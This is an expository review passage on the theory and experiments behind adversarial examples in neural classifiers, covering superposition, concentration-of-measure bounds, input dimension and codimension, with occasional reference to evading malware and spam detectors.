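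Two later papers each changed one part of this set-up and got robust networks. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, which leads units to align with individual clusters. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Averaging*, kept the ReLU and proved that each unit's weights come to approximate an average of cluster centres. When they labelled the training data by cluster instead of only by class, the network learned the clusters separately, and they could derive a robust two-class classifier from it. The equivalent for malware would be to label samples by family, which is plausible to try. But the proof covers only two-layer networks and clusters at right angles, and malware families that share code are unlikely to be so neatly separated.

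### Networks that store more than they have room for

A more recent explanation concerns how networks represent concepts. A layer turns the input into a list of numbers, and a network can represent a concept such as "fur" as a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer with 100 numbers has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents more concepts than that, some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. They usually call the concepts "features", but here the word refers to something computed inside the network, not to a measured input of a classifier.

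Overlap does little harm when few concepts are present at once. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and the network filters out any "cat" signal below 0.3. An ordinary image contains two of the other concepts at strength 1, which produces a false signal of 0.2, below the threshold. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 produces a false signal of $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, which is above it. As in the linear argument, many small changes add up, but here they are multiplied by overlaps instead of weights.

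In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 input values into 20 internal ones and then reconstruct them. When the inputs were sparser, the networks stored more concepts per dimension. Vulnerability rose with the number of concepts per dimension, except for a dip where concepts were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and superposition. It also made networks more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so vulnerability doesn't depend only on the amount of superposition.

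Nobody can read the concepts of a large network directly, so Gorton and Lewis studied real image classifiers with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's values from a few active items in a long learned list. Its errors were smaller on more robust versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They took this as a sign of less superposition because they could think of no other explanation. But in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the measure has untested confounds, since it records how easy a layer is to reconstruct and not how many concepts it stores. Gorton and Lewis also acknowledge that they could not vary superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

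#### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition differently and got a different answer. They also used a sparse autoencoder, but calculated the share $p_i$ of its total activity that belongs to each item $i$. The effective number of concepts is then

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

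$F$ is 4 when four items are equally active, and close to 1 when one item accounts for nearly all the activity. The degree of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units in the layer.

By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making the network more robust. The number of effective concepts tended to grow when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and to shrink when the task was complex or the network was small. If superposition made these networks vulnerable, it should have fallen whenever they became more robust. But both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's own concepts, so the disagreement may come partly from how superposition was measured.

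*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features. Elimadi trained small reconstruction networks on 30 inputs whose values were multiplied by 6 and 70 whose values were multiplied by 0.2, and called the weaker ones non-robust. At each of four sparsity levels, adversarial training made the networks drop exactly those 70.

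This result largely follows from the set-up. The attacker's ℓ2 budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the average length of an input, and none of the weak inputs exceeds 0.2. The attack could therefore erase or swamp any weak input, so a network trained against it gained little by keeping them. Elimadi also chose the four levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. Non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense help to predict a label, but these networks had no labels to predict.

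#### Tests with known directions

The best-controlled evidence comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer of a classifier, where each class has a known direction. If $E$ is the matrix that maps inputs to internal values, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions of the true class and the attacker's target, the most effective ℓ2 change in a linear network is

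$$\delta \propto E^{\top}(w_k - w_j) .$$

In small linear networks, the changes found by gradient attacks closely matched the direction $E^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This isn't strong evidence for superposition by itself, because that direction is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, so gradient attacks should find it whether or not the feature directions overlap.

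Their other tests are more informative. When they gave a network as many internal dimensions as classes, the class directions settled at right angles to each other and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robustness fell steadily. They also varied how the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and an attack on one network fooled a second network 5% of the time. When correlations linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and attacks transferred 98% of the time. Correlations in the data may therefore help an attacker who has only a substitute classifier, because they give separately trained networks the same weaknesses.

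Stevinson and colleagues then trained larger image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes very well when the layer had 2 dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had 10 (0.16). Stronger weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a deliberately narrow layer. It reduced the layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions it effectively used, from 29 to 6 while the ambient dimension stayed at 384, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

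Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but haven't shown that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues agree, and say it is unresolved how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. They note that the image classifiers' robustness stayed low and roughly constant as the width of the narrow layer varied. Going from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between CIFAR-10's class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, so if that overlap had been the main weakness, the wider networks should have been much harder to fool. Either the damaging overlaps are in earlier layers, where nobody has yet measured them reliably, or these networks have other weaknesses that are just as easy to exploit.

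## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes evasion inevitable

The explanations so far attribute evasion to particular classifiers or the way designers train them. According to several theorems from 2018 and 2019, an attacker can, under certain conditions, evade any classifier with small changes if the inputs have enough dimensions. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of substantial probability.

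### Why most of a sphere is near its equator

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, 55% of the surface is in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,001 dimensions, the figure is more than 99.5%. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 1,001 coordinates, each coordinate is typically about 0.03 in size, and hardly any point is far from the equator.

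The isoperimetric inequality shows that any region covering half the sphere has at least as many points near it as a hemisphere does. So if a classifier labels half of a 1,001-dimensional sphere legitimate, more than 99.5% of all points are legitimate or within 0.1 of the legitimate region. Two random points are about 1.41 apart, so 0.1 is a short distance.

### Rare errors close to most inputs

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks on artificial data where the right answer is known everywhere. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) recounts their finding that above about 60 dimensions, a search could find points that a network confidently misclassified, even when the network had made no errors on a huge test set.

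Concentration of measure explains how errors can be rare and still be close to many points. Suppose a network misclassifies one point in a million on the inner sphere. Among error regions of that size, a round cap has the fewest points near it, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes for these data. Even if the errors form such a cap, at least half of the inner sphere is within about 0.21 of an error in 500 dimensions, and within about 0.05 in 10,000.

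High-dimensional geometry makes a classifier's errors easy to reach but doesn't cause them. A rule that classifies inputs by whether their length is above 1.15 makes no errors on these data, and an attacker has to change the length by 0.15 to fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples, while standard networks become extremely hard to train robustly as the dimension grows.

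*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any input space with strong enough concentration. If a classifier has a non-negligible error rate in such a space, most inputs are close to one that it misclassifies. This proves that evasions exist, but an attacker still has to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) showed that when the features are independent, an attacker can find an evasion in polynomial time, with a total change that grows more slowly than the number of features.

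Real features are rarely independent, so it matters how concentrated real data are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates concentration from samples of image data and concludes that it isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

### A bound that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. Their main theorem is about inputs whose $n$ features all range from 0 to 1, so that they fill an $n$-dimensional cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random input from that class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance $\epsilon$ of a different label, with probability at least

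$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon} .$$

(The printed theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the proof gives $\pi$.)

$U$ is the class's highest density, scaled so that data spread evenly over the whole cube have a density of 1. If legitimate and malicious inputs each fill half of the cube evenly, $U$ is 2 for both, and with $\epsilon = 1$ the bound is 98.6%.

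The number of features doesn't appear in this formula, so the bound on the total ℓ2 change is the same for a million features as for a hundred. For other ways of measuring the change, the bound does depend on the number of features. The table shows how large a change is enough to move about 99% of the points in the cube into any region that fills half of it, based on Shafahi and colleagues' inequalities.

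| Features | Features changed (ℓ0) | Total ℓ1 change | Total ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 9.3 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 230 | 93 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,300 | 930 | 0.93 |

Going from 100 features to a million lowers the share of features changed from 23% to 0.23%, but raises the number changed a hundredfold. Higher dimension therefore helps the attacker when the change is measured per feature, but hurts or makes no difference when it is measured in total. The $\sqrt{d}$ growth of gradients in untrained networks follows the same pattern.

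The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. It guarantees only that changing each feature by up to 0.93, almost its full range, is enough. Shafahi and colleagues note that a much better general bound isn't possible for the cube. Suppose a classifier looks only at whether one feature is above 0.5. The attacker has to change that feature, by 0.25 on average, and changing the others doesn't help. So the theorem doesn't explain why changes of 0.03 per pixel fool image classifiers.

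#### What the density limit does

The bound is useful only if $U$ is small. Suppose every feature of a legitimate input lies in the lower half of its range, and every feature of a malicious input in the upper half. Each class then fits in a box that takes up $2^{-n}$ of the cube's volume, so $U$ is at least $2^n$. With 100 features, the bound stays below zero until $\epsilon$ reaches about 4.6, so it guarantees nothing for smaller $\epsilon$.

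A classifier that checks whether the average feature is above 0.5 does well on these data. If each class fills its box evenly, the attacker typically has to change every feature by 0.25, for a total ℓ2 change of 2.5. With 10,000 features, the total rises to 25, for the same reason as in the earlier example of 100 equally weighted features.

The theorem also allows an input's true class to change when the input moves. If legitimate and malicious inputs each fill half the cube, most malicious inputs are close to truly legitimate points. Moving a malicious input to one of those points would not be evasion, because the result would be harmless. The theorem describes a useful attack only if the input's true class stays the same when it moves by up to $\epsilon$.

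Shafahi and colleagues also discuss classifiers that can answer "don't know". Such a classifier could get around the theorem by giving class labels only to small regions around real data. They object that an attacker could still degrade the classifier by pushing inputs into the "don't know" region. If a detector blocks whatever it doesn't recognise, this attack would cause false alarms but wouldn't let malicious inputs through.

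### Why copied pixels don't count

Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged images to separate the effect of dimension from that of the data. They replaced each pixel of an MNIST handwritten digit with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels, which multiplies the number of features by $b^2$. They proved that every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to a change of ℓ2 size $\epsilon$ if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to a change of ℓ2 size $b\epsilon$.

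Each half of the proof turns one classifier into another:

1. A classifier for enlarged images also works on small ones if we enlarge them first. To fool it on the enlarged image, the attacker copies a successful change to the small image into the blocks. Each altered value then appears $b^2$ times, so the ℓ2 size grows by a factor of $b$.
2. A classifier for small images also works on enlarged ones if we average each block first. Averaging reduces a change of ℓ2 size $b\epsilon$ to at most $\epsilon$, so fooling this classifier takes at least $b$ times as much change as fooling the original.

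With $b = 2$, fooling the best possible classifier therefore takes twice the total ℓ2 change, but the same average squared change per pixel. The bound doesn't contradict this, because enlarged images occupy a vanishingly small part of their cube. As Shafahi and colleagues put it, $U$ grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the added dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues found that networks trained normally on enlarged digits were much easier to fool than those trained on the original digits, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found with photographs. After adversarial training, each doubling of the image's width roughly doubled the ℓ2 change needed to fool the network, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks are near the theoretical limit. But any network that averages the copies of each pixel would show the same doubling, however far it was from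 the limit.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 features. Networks trained on the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Photographs vary in more ways than digits do, so their classes are less tightly concentrated and $U$ is smaller. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

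### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, studied what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier's error rate stays at or below $\delta$ when an attacker can change each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to $\epsilon$. They prove that at least one class must then keep a share $1-\delta$ of its inputs in a set $S$ with

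$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-\epsilon n},$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be packed in this way, with a somewhat larger share allowed outside the set. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such classes localised.

The proof uses the fact that in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Removing a layer 0.05 thick from a ball of radius 1 leaves 86% of the volume in 3 dimensions and 0.6% in 100. An input is safe only if it lies more than $\epsilon$ inside its class's region, so a class that spread evenly over its region would have almost no safe inputs.

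A small volume is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since two classes could share the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on distance. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share $\delta$ of its inputs, and at most a share $\gamma$ of its inputs lie within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Then a classifier exists whose error rate under attack is at most $\delta+\gamma$. It assigns a class's label to every point within $\epsilon$ of that class's set, so an input from the set keeps its label after a move of up to $\epsilon$ unless it started within $2\epsilon$ of another class's set.

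One of their examples shows how Shafahi and colleagues' bound can fail completely on a sphere. Half the inputs belong to a class whose distances from a fixed point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The first class has unlimited density at the fixed point, so the bound guarantees nothing. A flat boundary that cuts the sphere at a distance of 0.1 from that point separates the classes, and an attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can push only 10% of the first class across it, in any number of dimensions.

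This result shows that the classifier exists but doesn't give a general way to train it. It also covers only attackers who start from an ordinary sample. Reverse mimicry starts from a legitimate file, so the finished file may be within $\epsilon$ of the legitimate set, where Pal and colleagues' classifier would label it legitimate.

### The same images at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the number of features ranged from 12,288 to 480,000 while the content stayed the same. The images came from three datasets. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 synthetic images, and the task is to tell which of 10 image generators made each one.

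#### How little space each class fills

To estimate how localised the classes are, they fitted a box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the class's principal components. They then calculated

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n} ,$$

so that the volume is $e^{-\lambda n}$ and $e^{-\lambda}$ is the typical width of a side. The method needs more images than features, so they used smaller resolutions for this step and generated at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and otherwise altering the originals.

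| $\lambda$ | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

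For the average VegSeed class, the box's typical side shrinks from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.05 at 96×96. We would expect much of this shrinkage, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, and exact copies would give the box zero volume. The method may also account for part of it. At 96×96 there are 27,648 features and not many more images than features, so the box is probably too thin in the directions where the images vary least.

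The bound now guarantees nothing for these images. A class that fits in a box of volume $e^{-\lambda n}$ has a $U$ of at least $e^{\lambda n}$. If $\gamma$ now stands for the mean squared change per feature, $\epsilon^2/n$, the bound is at most

$$1 - \frac{e^{\,n(\lambda-\pi\gamma)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}} .$$

With thousands of features, this is positive only if $\gamma$ is at least roughly $\lambda/\pi$. For the average VegSeed class at 32×32, that threshold is 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the full range in every pixel, enough to turn any picture solid grey. The attacks that worked in practice needed a $\gamma$ of about 0.0001 or less.

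The localisation estimates don't show that robust classifiers exist either. They are consistent with Pal and colleagues' necessary condition, but the sufficient condition also requires the classes to be far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images. The boxes around whole datasets are almost as thin as those around single classes, so a class can be localised in this sense without being well separated from the others.

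#### What happened under attack

Since theory couldn't settle the question, they trained 192 networks, one for every combination of three datasets, four resolutions, four designs and four treatments. Three of the designs were convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet50), and the fourth added a small classifier to CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. The treatments were ordinary training, adversarial training, compressing the input with JPEG, and removing noise from it.

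They attacked each network by following its gradient until it first made an error, and tuned the attack to keep the change small. They then recorded the mean squared change enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this figure for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB. They conclude that attacks consistently become easier as dimension increases.

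The mean squared change $\gamma$ is an average over the $n$ features, so the total ℓ2 change is $\sqrt{n\gamma}$. The number of features rises 39-fold, so the total falls only if the mean squared change falls by more than a factor of 39. The table gives the total change for some of the convolutional networks. It leaves out CLIP, which resizes every image to 224 pixels a side.

| Network | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Total ℓ2, 64 pixels | Total ℓ2, 400 pixels |
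|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, EfficientNet, undefended | 0.0000283 | 0.00000285 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Food-30, MobileNet, undefended | 0.0000125 | 0.000000449 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Food-30, ResNet50, adversarially trained | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet, undefended | 0.00000636 | 0.000000758 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet50, undefended | 0.00000693 | 0.0000000526 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
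| ResynthDB, MobileNet, adversarially trained | 0.0000711 | 0.000000208 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

As resolution increases, the mean squared change for the undefended EfficientNet on VegSeed falls tenfold, while the total change doubles. The total also rises for every convolutional network on Food-30. Measured by total change, these networks become harder to fool, which is the opposite of the study's conclusion. On ResynthDB, the total falls for 7 of the 12 convolutional networks, so those become easier to fool by both measures.

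The $\sqrt{d}$ result for untrained networks also predicts a 39-fold fall, since it implies a constant total ℓ2 change. The best possible classifier for copied pixels would show no fall. The Food-30 networks are between these two cases, which suggests that they use some but not all of the redundancy in the extra pixels. The seven ResynthDB networks do worse than the untrained prediction. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a task depends on weak cues. Image generators may also leave traces in fine detail that shrinking removes, so the networks for large and small images may rely on different evidence.

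Higher resolution therefore helps attackers who must keep the change to each pixel small, but often not those limited by the total change. Networks for larger images were also generally more accurate on unattacked images, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that they may still classify more images correctly overall when attacks are very small. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) resized three collections of small images and found that robustness generally fell as the images grew. But robustness was also worse for the very smallest images against all but one of the attacks, perhaps because networks overfitted those images.

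### Forcing a particular wrong answer

An attacker may need a specific wrong label. If a detector sorts programs into legitimate software and 20 malware families, an attacker gains little by getting malware assigned to the wrong family. If the detector has only two classes, legitimate and malware, any misclassified malware is labeled legitimate, as the attacker wants.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to these targeted attacks. If the classifier gives every class at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, the attacker can reach any chosen class by adding

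$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

to the total ℓ2 distance in the original guarantee. For 30 equal regions, that is 1.04, whatever the number of features. Spread over more and more pixels, a fixed extra distance becomes negligible per pixel. The theorem needs a limited $U$, though, so for real images it has the same problem as the original.

In the experiments, the average targeted attack on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.9 at 400, where the changes were so small that the ratios may be unreliable. The hardest target class needed up to 6.5 times as much.

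The extra change required therefore shrinks per pixel, as the theorem predicts, but the total doesn't always shrink. On Food-30, the gap between the total ℓ2 changes for the two kinds of attack grew from about 1.7 to 3.2.

### Geometry, data or networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of dimension comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the properties of neural networks. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, because shrinking an image to reduce its dimension also changes its detail and the network trained on it.

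Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation that depends on the network. They estimate that, for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the set of all inputs assigned to a class with at least 90% confidence extends in about 3,000 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost any input. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, raising the set's dimension from very low to 3,072 cuts the average squared distance to it from about 500 to 50.

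In tests on 18 networks, the more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its sets tended to be and the further those sets were from random inputs. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions. Samples from most sets looked like noise, but samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional sets, in the most robust networks, showed recognisable animals.

The sampling method may account for part of this pattern. Each sample started as random noise, which varies in every dimension, and was altered until the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, a slight alteration is enough, so the samples stay close to the noise and have nearly as many dimensions. The network's vulnerability could then cause both the high dimension and the short distance that are meant to explain it.

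## Which directions an attacker needs and what finding them costs

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features, but real photographs differ in far fewer ways. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates the intrinsic dimension of two image collections using three standard methods.

| Images | Features | Local principal components | Distances to five neighbours | Distances to two neighbours |
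|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |

The methods differ on which collection is simpler, so intrinsic dimension is only a rough measure. But by every method, the images hardly vary in at least 95% of the available directions. An attacker can still move an input in those directions, where the classifier has had almost no examples to learn from. If the ambient dimension is $D$ and the intrinsic dimension is $d$, the codimension is $D-d$.

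### Weights that training never corrects

Suppose a spam filter counts the links, images and emoji in each email, and no training email contains any emoji. The training data then lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to the feature's value, so the emoji weight keeps its starting value, which is usually random. If the trained weights are 2 for links and 1 for images, and the emoji weight started at −3, a spam message with three links scores 6. Adding three emoji lowers the score to −3, and the message gets through. Testing the filter on mail like the training emails wouldn't reveal the problem, because the emoji weight has no effect on messages without emoji.

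Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that this also happens in neural networks when the data lie in a flat subspace and training adjusts only the first layer. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units respond to an input, the network's slope in the unused directions is very likely to be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(D-d)}{2mD}} .$$

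When half the units respond and 90% of the directions are unused, this is 0.47 for any number of features. A typical input's length grows as $\sqrt{D}$, but the network's output for inputs near the boundary grows much more slowly, so the change an attacker needs shrinks relative to the input as $D$ grows. Melamed and colleagues also found a single direction that works for every input in the subspace, although some inputs have to move further than others.

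The proof about that direction requires many more unused directions than hidden units. For images the size of MNIST digits, it covers networks with at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues consider this a limitation of their proof technique and saw similar behavior in experiments with deeper networks.

Smaller starting weights or weight decay can reduce the problem. If weight decay removes 0.01% of each weight at every training step, an unused weight falls to 0.7% of its starting value after 50,000 steps. On digits reduced to 32 principal components, smaller starting weights made unrestricted attacks harder but had almost no effect on attacks within those 32 components.

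### Differences between clusters

Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover starting weights aren't the main cause of vulnerability, because with enough training the other weights grow until the leftovers hardly matter. In their model, each cluster of data has a small random offset outside the directions in which its points vary. The offset is the same for every point in a cluster but differs between clusters, so it helps a network tell them apart, and training gives it weight. The offset directions are therefore not strictly unused, and an attacker can fool the network by shifting an input against the offsets.

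Their theorem gives upper limits on the change an attacker needs. If the intrinsic dimension and the length of the offsets stay fixed, the limits depend on the ambient dimension as follows:

$$\ell_2:\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-d/D}} \qquad\qquad \ell_\infty:\ \frac{\sqrt{D\,\log(2(D-d))}}{D-d} .$$

With $d=100$, increasing the number of features from 200 to 2,000 lowers the ℓ2 limit by 27% and the ℓ∞ limit by 79%. With still more features, the ℓ2 limit levels off while the ℓ∞ limit keeps falling towards zero. Most of the attacker's advantage therefore comes from spreading a similar total change over more features.

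Haldar and colleagues added plain grey borders to MNIST digits. As the border widened, the total ℓ2 change needed to fool their networks fell, then levelled off, whereas a classifier that ignored the border would have stayed exactly as hard to fool. Features that carry no information can therefore make a trained network easier to fool, even when the attack is measured by its total ℓ2 change.

They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs of 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The number of features rose 25-fold from the smallest size to the largest, while one estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. Networks for larger photographs were more vulnerable under the same ℓ∞ limit. That result doesn't show whether the total change needed to fool a network fell, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that this total often rises with resolution.

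### Covering the space around the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes the same difficulty geometrically. An attacker who can move any real input by up to $\epsilon$ can reach every point in a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the data. The tube extends in all $D$ directions, even if the data lie on a flat surface.

They tested this with two parallel squares, one for each class, that were 20 units wide and 2 units apart. Balls of radius 1 around 450 training points covered both squares, but at most about $3.5/D$ of the tube, or 35% in 10 dimensions and 3.5% in 100. Adversarial training within the balls therefore leaves most of the tube untested. Networks trained this way still failed after changes smaller than 1, and the change needed shrank as the codimension grew. Using 6,498 training points helped but didn't solve the problem.

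A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors in the same test. Moving an input by $t$ in an unused direction adds $t^2$ to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest point, and so the label, stays the same however many unused directions there are.

The guarantee assumes that the classes don't overlap. When labels are uncertain, a classifier that uses only a few neighbours isn't robust. *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites a proof that, with $n$ training points, the number of neighbours needed for robustness grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{Dn\log n}$.

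Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the share of attacks on networks trained to separate two concentric circles that pointed within 10 degrees of the directions perpendicular to the data. The last column gives the share expected if the attacks pointed in random directions.

| Codimension | Attacks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

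The first two rows are good evidence that attacks move inputs away from the data, but the last two are not, because almost any direction points away from the data in a space with hundreds of unused directions.

### When intrinsic dimension matters

Nearest-neighbour methods have a different weakness. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack*, link the vulnerability of these methods to intrinsic dimension itself. Suppose the number of data points within a distance $r$ of a query grows as $r^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the local intrinsic dimension. To move a point from rank $k_x$ among the query's neighbours to rank $k_t$, an attacker has to cover this share of its distance from the query:

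$$1-\left(\frac{k_t}{k_x}\right)^{1/\ell} \approx \frac{\ln(k_x/k_t)}{\ell} .$$

Moving the hundredth neighbour into first place takes 37% of the distance when $\ell=10$ but only 4.5% when $\ell=100$, because in higher dimensions the hundredth neighbour is hardly further away than the first. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval* (2020) confirms that the required share falls as $\ell$ grows and shows that it also varies less from case to case.

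In Haldar and colleagues' simulations with 2,000 features, networks became more robust as intrinsic dimension rose, which seems to contradict the nearest-neighbour result. But that result is about the size of the change to the input relative to a distance in the data, whereas Haldar and colleagues measured its absolute size. The typical distance between cluster centres in their simulations grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so quadrupling the intrinsic dimension also doubles that distance.

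The two claims are compatible because they concern different classifiers and different directions. Extra unused directions can weaken a neural network without affecting a nearest-neighbour classifier. High intrinsic dimension can weaken a nearest-neighbour classifier even without unused directions.

### Attacks that stay within the data

An attacker can also restrict changes to the directions in which real data vary. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Stutz and others found in 2019 that ordinary adversarial examples leave those directions, and argued that examples which stay within them are generalisation errors. These are mistakes on inputs that could have come from the data, such as when a spam filter misses a message much like those spammers already send. More training data should reduce these errors, but it can't correct the emoji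 weight if the new emails contain no emoji either.

For security detectors, it also matters whether real objects can exist outside the region the data covers. The bytes sent, bytes received and total bytes of network connections lie on a plane in three dimensions. An attacker can't leave that plane, because the detector computes the total from the other two. A spammer, however, can leave the region the data covers by adding emoji, even though nobody has done so yet.

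### Attacks in randomly chosen directions

Some attackers control only part of the input, such as one sensor out of ten. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* by restricting a gradient attack on each image to a random subspace, usually a random set of pixel values. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The ImageNet network had 150,528 input features.

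If the subspace has $v$ dimensions and the attacker has an ℓp budget of $\epsilon$, the success rate depended almost entirely on

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{v}{D}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

for $p>1$. The table shows how many times larger the budget must be to keep the same success rate.

| Share of dimensions available | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 10 |
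| 1% | 10 | 100 |

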